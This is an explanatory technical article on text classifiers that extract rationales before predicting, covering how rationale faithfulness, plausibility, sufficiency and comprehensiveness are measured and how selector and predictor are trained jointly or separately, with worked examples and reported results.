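# Text models that extract a rationale before predicting, and how rationale quality is measured

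## What a rationale is and what is asked of it

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news article. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which return a probability for each label but no reason. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) said this was not good enough in medicine, where a prediction can decide a patient's treatment and somebody has to be able to check what it is based on. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) also worried that without a trustworthy explanation, nobody can tell whether a model is using a sensitive feature such as gender.

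A rationale is a subset of the input text offered as the reason for a prediction. Take a one-line film review, "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", whose correct label is positive. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Here each of the ten words is one token. A person who had to justify the label might mark the last four:

| Token | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | truly | superb |
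|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The human rationale consists of the words or sentences that an annotator marked as supporting the correct label, here "acting is truly superb". The mask is the row of zeros and ones. The complement is the remaining text, "The plot is thin but the".

People can also explain a label in their own words. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations. In one of their examples, the task is to compare a sentence saying that a race dog runs on the track with one saying that a race dog runs around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." An extract can only include words from the input, such as "track" and "yard", and the reader has to connect them. But because an extract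 adds nothing to the input, a researcher can feed it back to a model and see what it predicts. Some labels have no extractable reason. For example, a comment is labeled "no attack" because it contains no insult, so an annotator has nothing to highlight.

### Where human rationales come from

Collecting rationales from people goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted more accurate classifiers. A long review contains hundreds of words, any of which might account for its label, and a learning algorithm needs a lot of data to identify the ones that matter. A person who has just read the review already has a fair idea which ones do. So one of the researchers went through 1,800 film reviews and highlighted the phrases that gave a reason to see the film or avoid it, about 8.6 phrases per review.

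For each highlighted phrase they built a contrast example, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, which in this case gave every word a weight and added the weights up. If x is a positive review, v its contrast example and w the list of weights, training pushed the classifier towards

w · x − w · v ≥ µ

where µ is a margin greater than or equal to zero. In words, the classifier should be less sure that a review is positive once the praise is gone. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Most annotators needed about twice as long to mark a review's phrases and its label as to mark the label alone.

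Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they did not need to mark everything. Of two paid students, one marked about 5 phrases per review and the other about 10, and only 42% of the second student's phrases overlapped with the first's. In a few cases, two annotators used the same words to support opposite labels, for instance "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave the worst accuracy of the five set-ups, worse even than training on reviews with those phrases cut out. This is weaker evidence against rationales than it seems, because Zaidan and colleagues shortened only the training reviews and tested the classifier on complete ones.

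### Selecting first and predicting afterwards

Lei and colleagues used the word "rationale" differently, for text that a model selects without seeing any human rationales during training. They required a rationale to be short and to lead, on its own, to nearly the same prediction as the full text. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the model should pick out something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

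The model has two stages. The selector takes the whole text and chooses the rationale. The predictor takes the rationale alone and gives the label. (Lei and colleagues called them generator and encoder, and other papers use other names.) Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole select-then-predict model m as

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

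Here x is the text as a sequence of tokens, and the selector m_s outputs a mask m_s(x). The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, which keeps tokens with a 1 and removes tokens with a 0. The predictor m_p receives only the remaining tokens. If the selector outputs 0000001111 for the film review, the predictor receives "acting is truly superb" but not the words about the thin plot.

Jacovi and Goldberg list what a user might want from this design. Somebody disputing a decision could complain that the model ignored a relevant passage, or that the selected passage does not support the label. A developer could separate errors where the model selected the wrong passage from those where it selected the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer the term "highlight" because "rationale" suggests human intent, but "rationale" remains the common term. The design is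 still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses the same masked input, and *MIL-BERT* (2026) lists selector-predictor models among the main approaches to explaining language classifiers.

The other approaches on that list mostly leave the classifier unchanged and explain it after training. They give each token an importance score. A gradient method computes how much the output would change if the token's numerical representation changed slightly. LIME, a method from 2016, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, describe both as post-hoc explanation. Turning such scores into a rationale requires a cut-off, such as keeping the four highest-scoring tokens, but the classifier had all ten tokens when it made its prediction. According to *Rationalizing Transformer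 Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), the motive for models that supply a rationale along with the label is that classifiers not designed to be explainable are difficult to explain.

### Why attention did not settle the matter

An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and passes on the weighted sum. For a time, these weights seemed to give neural networks built-in importance scores, because a large weight on "superb" appears to show that the word mattered.

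But the weight belongs to a position inside the network, and by then the position no longer stands for one word. Earlier layers have turned each token into a contextualised representation, a list of numbers that also carries information from neighbouring tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, a widely used language model of the time, by using gradients to estimate how much of each representation came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed the most to the representation for about 30% of tokens.

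Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradient scores. In recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information along, the two correlated only weakly, at about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. The correlation was about 0.65 in a simpler network that does not mix tokens before the attention layer, which is consistent with mixing being the cause of the weak correlation. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases.

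Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by explanation. They argued that attention offers an explanation, and that the existence of another one does not refute it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one text at a time, separately from the network that computes them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to produce deviant weights, the deviations were less extreme. The deviant weights were also much worse than the ordinary ones at guiding a simpler classifier on film-review sentences, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.592 against 0.824. So ordinary attention weights carry some information about which words matter.

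Those experiments used older networks, but later work points the same way. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compared four measures of token importance in language models with seven to eight billion parameters by removing tokens' contributions and measuring the effect on performance. Raw attention weights came last. The best measure also accounted for the size and direction of what each token adds to the layer's output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) takes the middle position that attention does not directly determine the output but can be a useful input to other explanation methods. That seems about right, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that the most attended words are a rationale.

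### Faithful and plausible

Much of the argument over attention arose because people wanted different things from an explanation. Most later work relies on the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. Researchers often measure a rationale's plausibility by its agreement with human rationales.

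An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. If a classifier labels the film review positive because it has learned that reviews containing "but" tend to be positive, then "but" is a faithful but implausible rationale, while "acting is truly superb" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations more dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

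Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

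The paper also argues against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so it is always possible to find an input where the two diverge. Every method would therefore fail a yes-or-no test, and the results wouldn't help a user choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead to assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They left the problem of measuring the degree of faithfulness to the field. They also insisted that models reputed to be interpretable by design, which include select-then-predict models, should face the same tests as everything else.

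### Sufficient and comprehensive

Two further properties concern how much of the evidence a rationale contains. A rationale is sufficient if one can predict the label from it about as well as from the full text. It is comprehensive if it takes in all the evidence for the label, so that the complement no longer gives the label away. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) states both as conditions. With X for the text, Y for the label, R for the rationale and Rᶜ for the complement, they are

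p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)  (sufficient)

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h  (comprehensive)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label remains, and h is some fixed gap. A third condition keeps the rationale short and in few pieces. Without it the entire text would count as its own sufficient rationale.

In the film review, "superb" is probably sufficient by itself. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example of a sufficient rationale that is not comprehensive. A reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that they are "not going to waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to predict a negative label, but if it is deleted, the label can still be predicted from the second.

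A rationale can arguably be good without being comprehensive. If "great" occurs twice in a review and an annotator marks only one occurrence, the annotator has still given a valid reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore regard comprehensiveness as a means of measuring faithfulness, because a researcher who deletes one "great" learns little if the model can still use the other. The relaxed guidelines of 2007 became a problem when DeYoung and colleagues included the same film reviews in ERASER, whose faithfulness scores compare predictions with and without the rationale. They had to collect new, more exhaustive annotations for part of the data.

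A rationale that is enough for a person may not be enough for a model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examined how a classifier's confidence changes when it receives only the human rationale. This change reflected the missing context's influence on the model, and a good score on this measure did not predict that rationales would improve classification.

Select-then-predict models appear to avoid much of this difficulty because the predictor sees only the rationale. Jain and colleagues call their version faithful by construction for that reason, and according to Jacovi and Goldberg, the literature generally accepts a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. The selector, however, had the full text. It could have classified the review as positive using any of the ten tokens, then selected words that would lead the predictor to the same label, or even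 encoded the label in the positions it selected. So "acting is truly superb" may not explain why the model as a whole classified the review as positive, even though the predictor saw only those words.

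## Training the selector and the predictor together

Lei and colleagues trained their model without human rationales, so the selector has to learn which words to pick by how well the predictor does with them, and the predictor has to learn its task from the words the selector picks. *Learn from A Rationalist* describes this as a "chicken and egg" problem, and much of the work since 2016 has aimed to keep the two stages from getting stuck.

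### How the selector chooses

Lei and colleagues' selector reads the text with recurrent networks in both directions, which gives each position t a list of numbers h_t describing the word and its context on either side. One more layer turns this list into a probability:

p(z_t = 1 | x) = σ(W h_t + b)

Here z_t is entry t of the mask, training adjusts W and b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the simpler version of the model, the selector draws each entry independently, so the probability of a whole mask for a text of l tokens is

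p(z | x) = p(z_1 | x) · p(z_2 | x) · … · p(z_l | x)

Suppose the selector gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the last four words of "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", and 0.1 to each of the other six. The mask 0000001111 has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. About two times out of three, the selector will draw a different mask, such as one that keeps only "acting is superb".

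When draws are independent, the selector's chance of picking "truly" does not depend on whether it has just picked "is", so it cannot coordinate its draws to form phrases. In the second version, which Lei and colleagues call recurrent, each probability also depends on the earlier draws, p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_{t−1}). A small extra recurrent layer tracks the earlier draws.

### The loss and the penalty

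The predictor in the beer experiments estimates a rating, which Lei and colleagues rescaled from 0–5 stars to a number y between 0 and 1. The loss on the rationale is the squared error:

L(z, x, y) = (prediction from the rationale − y)²

If this were the whole objective, the selector could simply pass on the entire text. So Lei and colleagues add a penalty:

Ω(z) = λ1‖z‖ + λ2 Σ|z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term counts the selected tokens. The second counts the breaks, meaning the places where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back, and so favours phrases over scattered words. The weights λ1 and λ2 are settings that the researcher chooses. Lei and colleagues used values of λ1 from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and made λ2 twice as large. With λ1 = 0.0003, two masks for the film review compare as follows:

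| Rationale | Mask | Tokens | Breaks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is truly superb | 0000001111 | 4 | 1 | 4λ1 + λ2 = 0.0018 |
| plot, thin, acting, superb | 0101001001 | 4 | 7 | 4λ1 + 7λ2 = 0.0054 |

Both masks select four words, but the scattered one has three times the penalty. Selecting only "superb" would reduce the penalty to 0.0009, but the total also includes the prediction error. If the correct rating is 1 and the predictor outputs 0.97 from the four adjacent words and 0.95 from "superb", the squared errors are 0.0009 and 0.0025. The totals are then 0.0027 and 0.0034, so the longer rationale is better. If λ1 were above about 0.00053, the single word would have the lower total. The length of a rationale therefore partly reflects the chosen value of λ1, and is by itself a poor measure of how much evidence the text contains.

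### Learning from sampled masks

Training should minimise the expected sum of the loss and the penalty over all the masks that the selector might draw. The ten-word review has 1,024 possible masks, but a beer review averages 145 words, which allows more than 10⁴³, too many to add up. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, does not work either. A tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged, so the gradient through the mask is zero.

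Lei and colleagues get around this by rewriting the gradient. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the selector's weights,

∇ Σ_z cost(z) p(z | x) = Σ_z cost(z) ∇p(z | x)

= Σ_z cost(z) p(z | x) ∇log p(z | x)

= E[cost(z) ∇log p(z | x)]

The first line holds because the selector's weights affect how likely each mask is but not the loss for a given mask. The second uses the rule that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, divided by p. The last line is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so it can be estimated by drawing a few masks, computing the loss for each, and averaging the resulting terms. This is a form of REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. REINFORCE isn't necessary for the predictor, whose gradient is the average of its ordinary gradients on the same sampled rationales.

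The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Take the single token "superb" and let p = σ(a) be the probability of selecting it, so that the gradient of log p(z) with respect to a is z − p. Suppose p is 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 when the selector picks "superb" and 0.5 when it does not. Picking the word gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and leaving it out gives 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The average is −0.10, which is the true gradient. Since training moves against the gradient, it raises the probability of "superb" on average. But half of the draws give +0.05, which lowers that probability even though the selector correctly picked the word.

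Subtracting a constant from the cost reduces the noise. With 0.3 subtracted, both draws give −0.10, and the average does not change because z − p averages to zero. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) review several more elaborate versions in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. In a full text, though, a constant cannot remove all the noise. There is one cost for the whole mask, so whether the selector draws "plot" or "thin" also changes the update for "superb". According to Jang and colleagues, the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample, here the number of tokens. Lei and colleagues suggested variance reduction as a possible improvement.

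### The beer reviews

Despite the noise, the method worked well on its first test. The website BeerAdvocate had about 1.5 million reviews in which users rated a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. For 994 of these reviews, annotators marked which aspect each sentence was about. Lei and colleagues trained a model for each of three aspects on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, which they chose to reduce the strong correlation between ratings of different aspects. They measured precision, the percentage of selected words that were in sentences about the right aspect.

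| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, recurrent draws | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The recurrent selector picked 14% of the words for appearance, and the other methods picked 13%. All of them picked 7% for smell and palate. The attention baseline read the whole review, and its rationale was the words with the highest weights. Precision was low in the first rounds of training and rose after a few more. The recurrent selector learned faster than the non-recurrent one, but they ended with similar results.

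This is good evidence that the selector finds the right part of a review. It is weaker evidence about the individual words, because "a" or "the" counts as correct if it is in the right sentence. Precision also doesn't measure how many relevant words the selector missed.

Lei and colleagues also tested their model on finding similar questions in the forum AskUbuntu, where question bodies are long and full of irrelevant detail. Using about 12% of the words in the bodies, the model scored 54.6 out of 100 on a ranking measure. This was slightly better than with the complete bodies (53.0), but worse than with the users' own titles (60.0), which serve as human-written summaries.

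### Masks that gradients can pass through

Later researchers mostly replaced REINFORCE, mainly with reparameterisation, which expresses a random draw as a fixed function of the selector's output and separately drawn noise. If the function is smooth enough, backpropagation can pass through it, and each token gets its own gradient instead of sharing one overall loss.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, did this with a distribution that they named HardKuma. For each token the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, a bell, slope or U over the interval from 0 to 1. The model then draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

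k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first step turns u into a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the draw's range to run from l, slightly below 0, to r, slightly above 1. The third sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives 1. With these settings, the mask value is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time.

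The other draws fall between 0 and 1, so a word with a value of 0.575 reaches the predictor in weakened form. Even after training, Bastings and colleagues let a token keep a fractional value when that is the most likely outcome. Tokens with a value of 0 still pass nothing to the predictor, but the mask is no longer strictly binary.

HardKuma also makes it easier to control length. The probability that a token's value is exactly 0 has a simple formula, so the expected number of selected tokens is

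Σ (1 − P(z_t = 0))

and this changes smoothly with the selector's weights. Bastings and colleagues set a target share of text and let training adjust the weight of the penalty, raising it while the selector picks too much and lowering it while it picks too little. On the beer reviews the model reached its targets of 13% and 7%. Precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for their own reimplementation of the 2016 model. On film-review sentences with five possible labels, HardKuma's accuracy was 45.8% with about 40% of the text. The REINFORCE model scored 42.2%, and a classifier that read everything scored 47.4%.

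The more common choice now is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. *Learn from A Rationalist* uses it and describes Gumbel-softmax as a standard component of rationale extraction. For each token the selector outputs one number for leaving the token out, Z_0, and one for selecting it, Z_1. The model adds random noise to each, G = −log(−log U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Taking whichever sum is larger is equivalent to drawing from the selector's probabilities. A soft version of the same choice is

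S_1 = exp((Z_1 + G_1)/τ) / [exp((Z_0 + G_0)/τ) + exp((Z_1 + G_1)/τ)]

where τ is a setting known as the temperature. The mask entry M is 1 if S_1 is above one half and 0 otherwise. The predictor receives the hard value M, but backpropagation treats M as if it were S_1:

∇M ≈ ∇S_1

If the sums for "superb" are 1.2 for selecting and 0.7 for leaving out, M is 1 at any temperature. S_1 is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, so a low temperature brings the soft value close to the hard one. The drawback is that low temperatures give most tokens almost no gradient and a few tokens a very large one. The slope of S_1 is S_1(1 − S_1)/τ, which is at most 0.25 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, it is about 0.07 for "superb" but would be 2.5 for a token whose two sums were equal. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training.

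They tested the method on images. In one task, a network with layers of 200 binary units predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE and 59.3 with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. However, the straight-through gradient is computed for a soft mask that the predictor never received. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, write that straight-through methods have lower variance than REINFORCE but are biased, so drawing more samples does not lead to the true gradient. ReinMax, a newer straight-through method, reduces the bias, but in one of their tests its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for the simplest straight-through method. They propose two estimators with less variance than ReinMax. Their experiments used networks that compress and reconstruct data, so it is unclear how much the estimators would improve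 rationale models.

### Selecting everything or nothing

Joint training can fail in an obvious way, with the selector picking every word or none. A large λ2 encourages this because selecting nothing or the whole text avoids the penalty on breaks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports this failure in its comparison models when they used stronger penalties on breaks, and suggests that the penalty overpowers the weak signal from REINFORCE. When Bastings and colleagues tried their automatic length control on the REINFORCE model, training became unstable, and in some cases the selector picked all the words.

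A common fix is to penalise distance from a target length instead of length itself. In *FR* (2022), Liu, Wang and colleagues use

Ω(z) = λ1 |‖z‖/l − α| + λ2 Σ|z_t − z_{t−1}|

where α is the desired share of the text. With α = 0.4, the mask for "acting is truly superb" has no length penalty, while the empty mask costs 0.4λ1 and the full mask 0.6λ1. This keeps the rationale at a sensible length, but it cannot ensure that the words are any good.

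### Interlocking

Liu and colleagues give an example of a rationale that is short and leads to the correct label but is useless. In a review that criticizes a beer's aroma with the words "stale cereal grains dominate", the model of Lei and colleagues selected only a hyphen and predicted "negative". Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained selector picks more or less at random and may happen to pick hyphens from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to associate hyphens with negative reviews. After that, the selector gets a low loss for picking hyphens in negative reviews, so it keeps picking them.

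In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues named this kind of trap interlocking and analysed it as a game. Imagine a text of two sentences, of which the selector must pick one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence. The predictor can specialise in either sentence. Both stages share the same payoff, which is the loss with a minus sign, so numbers closer to zero are better:

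| | Predictor specialises in sentence 1 | Predictor specialises in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1, in the top left. Suppose training starts in the bottom right, at −2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the payoff falls to −10, because the predictor has never learned to use that sentence. If only the predictor switches, the payoff falls to −20. Both would have to switch at once to reach −1, but training by small steps doesn't push either one toward the switch.

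The selector can still get stuck on the worse sentence when its selection probabilities change gradually. Let q be the probability that it picks sentence 1. A predictor that specialises in sentence 1 has an expected loss of q + 20(1 − q), and one that specialises in sentence 2 has an expected loss of 10q + 2(1 − q). Suppose the predictor always adopts the specialisation with the lower expected loss. The loss then rises from 2 at q = 0 to about 7.3 at q = 2/3, before falling to 1 at q = 1. A selector that starts with q below 2/3 therefore moves towards sentence 2, the worse choice.

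Yu and colleagues prove that this hump is general. If the predictor adapts fully, the loss is a concave function of the selector's probabilities q, so it bulges upwards and can have local minima at many of its corners. This is because the expected loss is linear in q for any fixed predictor, and the minimum of several linear functions is always concave. HardKuma and Gumbel-softmax therefore do not prevent interlocking. They estimate the slope more accurately, but following even the exact slope can lead to a poor minimum.

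Yu and colleagues deliberately induced this failure to see how bad it could get. Beer reviews usually open with the beer's appearance, so the first sentence rarely contains evidence about aroma or palate. The researchers trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 rounds and then started normal joint training. They scored the selected rationales by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of the human rationale that the model selected) on a scale up to 100. After 20 rounds, the model of Lei and colleagues picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews for aroma, with an F1 of 11.0. For palate, it picked the first sentence in every review and its F1 was 0.6, yet it predicted 75.6% of the labels correctly.

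The bad start was artificial, but ordinary training showed signs of the same problem. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on aroma or palate, it selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than a fifth of reviews during the first seven rounds.

### Keeping the predictor from adapting too early

Yu and colleagues' own remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through attention weights. Under certain assumptions, the loss with soft weights is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. But that minimum usually mixes both sentences and may even put more weight on the worse one, so the weights alone would make a poor rationale. A2R therefore uses the selector's output both as attention weights for the new predictor and as the basis for the hard mask. The selector learns from the attention predictor's loss plus a term that penalises disagreement between the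 two predictors. After training, A2R drops the attention predictor and keeps the one that reads the hard rationale.

After 20 rounds of bad training on aroma, A2R reached an F1 of 46.3, against 11.0 for the plain model. On palate it failed as completely as the plain model, with an F1 of 0.6. Yu and colleagues then removed the disagreement term. In theory, this should have prevented interlocking altogether, but the model still failed. They suspect that the overtrained predictor's gradients were too small to learn from. In normal training, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate. It made almost no difference on appearance, where they had seen no severe interlocking.

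A simpler remedy is to slow the predictor's training. Liu and colleagues trained the 2016 model with 25 combinations of learning rates, the settings that control how far each training step moves the weights. The best F1 was 72.9, with the predictor's rate at a fifth of the selector's. When they raised the predictor's rate to equal the selector's, F1 fell to 55.7. The worst F1 was 34.5, with the predictor's rate at ten times the selector's. This fits the account of interlocking well, since a slow predictor has less chance to specialise in the selector's early mistakes. But researchers have to find the right ratio by trial and error.

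Folded rationalization (FR) avoids the search by giving both stages the same encoder, the part of the network that turns words into representations. Only their final layers are separate. Because the shared encoder also reads the full text during selection, it cannot adapt to the rationales alone. Liu and colleagues prove that in a perfectly trained FR model the predictor gives the same output for every rationale that consists only of uninformative tokens, so it could no longer use hyphens to tell negative reviews from positive ones. They acknowledge that the proof is about idealised models. The table gives their paper's F1 scores on beer reviews, with normal training in the first three columns and 20 rounds of bad training in the last two.

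| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Aroma, bad start | Palate, bad start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 46.3 | 0.6 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 52.9 |

FR looks clearly better, especially after a bad start, but the comparison in the last two columns is not quite fair because Liu and colleagues copied the other two models' figures from Yu and colleagues, whose models selected whole sentences, while FR selects tokens. The ranking of the older methods is also less settled than either paper suggests. A2R did worse than the plain model on palate in Liu and colleagues' reimplementation, but 7 points better in Yu and colleagues' results.

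Liu and colleagues also tried corrupting the selector by first training it to include or omit a review's first token depending on the label, so that the choice revealed the label to the predictor. In the most extreme version, the 2016 model ended with 87.6% accuracy and a rationale F1 of 8.8, compared with 84.8% and 51.0 for FR. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would have favored the 2016 model, despite its much worse rationales.

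In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest a way to detect this problem without human rationales, which is to give the predictor the full text. A predictor that has learned what words mean should still predict well, while one that has learned to look for hyphens may not. They trained the 2016 model with five different settings on hotel reviews and found that the predictor's accuracy on full texts rose and fell with the quality of the rationales. Five runs are not many, and a predictor trained on short extracts could do badly on a full text simply because it has never seen one, but the check is easy to run. Their own method builds on the same idea by training a separate classifier on full texts, freezing it, and using it during joint training to check that the rationale still matches the text. Because the frozen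 classifier never learns from the selector's choices, it cannot adapt to bad ones.

### Self-training and distillation

The 2025 self-training method goes further and stops training the classifier on rationales at all. A single transformer reads the full text and outputs both the label probabilities and, for each possible label c, a mask m with values between 0 and 1. The mask then produces two altered texts:

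x_c = m · x + (1 − m) · b

x̄_c = (1 − m) · x + m · b

Here x stands for the words' numerical representations and b for an uninformative filler, so the first text keeps the words the mask marks and the second keeps the rest. Both go back through the same model. The loss is lower when the first text leads to the correct label and the second does not. Training changes how the model produces masks, but it never teaches the model to classify the altered texts. That removes the loop in which a predictor adapts to poor selections. Since nothing is sampled, REINFORCE is not needed. The method spreads each word's score to its neighbours to get phrases without a penalty on breaks.

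*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports a classification F1 of 97.5 on film reviews, compared with 96.5 for an ordinary classifier and 93.0 for a model of the 2016 type. When each method selected as many tokens as the annotators had, the F1 for agreement with human rationales was 54.4 for self-training, 50.8 for the 2016 type and 48.6 for A2R. The gap was wider on a harder task, abstracts from invasion biology labelled with the hypotheses they address, where self-training scored 41.6, the 2016 type 27.0 and A2R 26.4. Part of that gap probably arises because an abstract can address several hypotheses, and the self-trained model produces a separate mask for each label while the other two produce only one mask.

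These are strong results, but the method is no longer select-then-predict, because the classifier takes the full text as input. The paper argues that its rationales are more faithful because they explain the classifier's decision instead of determining it. That may be true, but the claim needs testing, as it would for any post-hoc explanation.

*Learn from A Rationalist* keeps the two stages but adds distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The teacher is a select-then-predict model built on BERT Base, and the students use smaller versions of BERT. A student's loss gives a weight of 0.3 to the usual joint objective and 0.7 to an imitation term, which compares the student's selection probabilities for every token, and its label probabilities, with the teacher's. Both models use the same Gumbel-softmax temperature, which falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student imitates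 soft selections at first and nearly all-or-nothing ones later.

On IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, distillation raised the larger student's accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% and the smaller one's from 86.3% to 89.2%. Both beat ordinary classifiers of the same size that read the full review, which scored 88.9% and 87.7%. In tests on small images, where the models select patches instead of words, the smallest student's accuracy was 79.7% without a teacher and 93.6% with one. It reached 93.0% when it imitated only the teacher's selections, but only 65% when it imitated only the teacher's predictions. This supports the idea that finding the right input is the hard part of joint training.

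The paper did not measure whether the rationales improved. It argues that agreement with human rationales is not an objective standard, since a faithful rationale need not be plausible, and it judges models by accuracy at a fixed rationale length. The objection to human agreement is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues' corrupted selector had the higher accuracy and almost useless rationales, so accuracy at a fixed length cannot replace a check on the rationales. Distillation also requires a teacher whose joint training went well, and a student that copies the teacher's selections will presumably copy its mistakes too.

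Joint training added very little once the student models had good selections to copy. One variant dropped the joint objective and trained each stage of the students separately on the teacher's output. The smallest student reached 92.8% accuracy on the images, less than a percentage point below the full method. The next size up reached 96.7%, compared with 96.8% for the full method.

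## Training the selector and the predictor separately

When the selector and predictor are trained jointly, an early mistake in one can distort what the other learns. Researchers can avoid this by training the selector first, on its own target, and then the predictor. The target can be human-marked evidence or importance scores from another classifier.

### Learning from marked evidence

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, built a pipeline of this kind. It takes an article of about 4,200 tokens and a question that names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and predicts whether the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not differ significantly. Doctors wrote and answered 10,137 such questions and marked the passages that supported their answers. The relevant passages depend on the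 question. In one article, the drug infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but patients on it took significantly more painkillers.

The selector learns from every sentence in the training articles, with a target of 1 if the sentence contains any marked words and 0 if not. The predictor then receives only the sentences the selector picks. Lehman and colleagues measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their neural pipelines scored 40 to 42. A network that read the whole article with attention scored 52, and even a network that received the question but not the article scored 47. The model scored 74 when it received the doctors' marked passages, so most of the difficulty was in finding the evidence.

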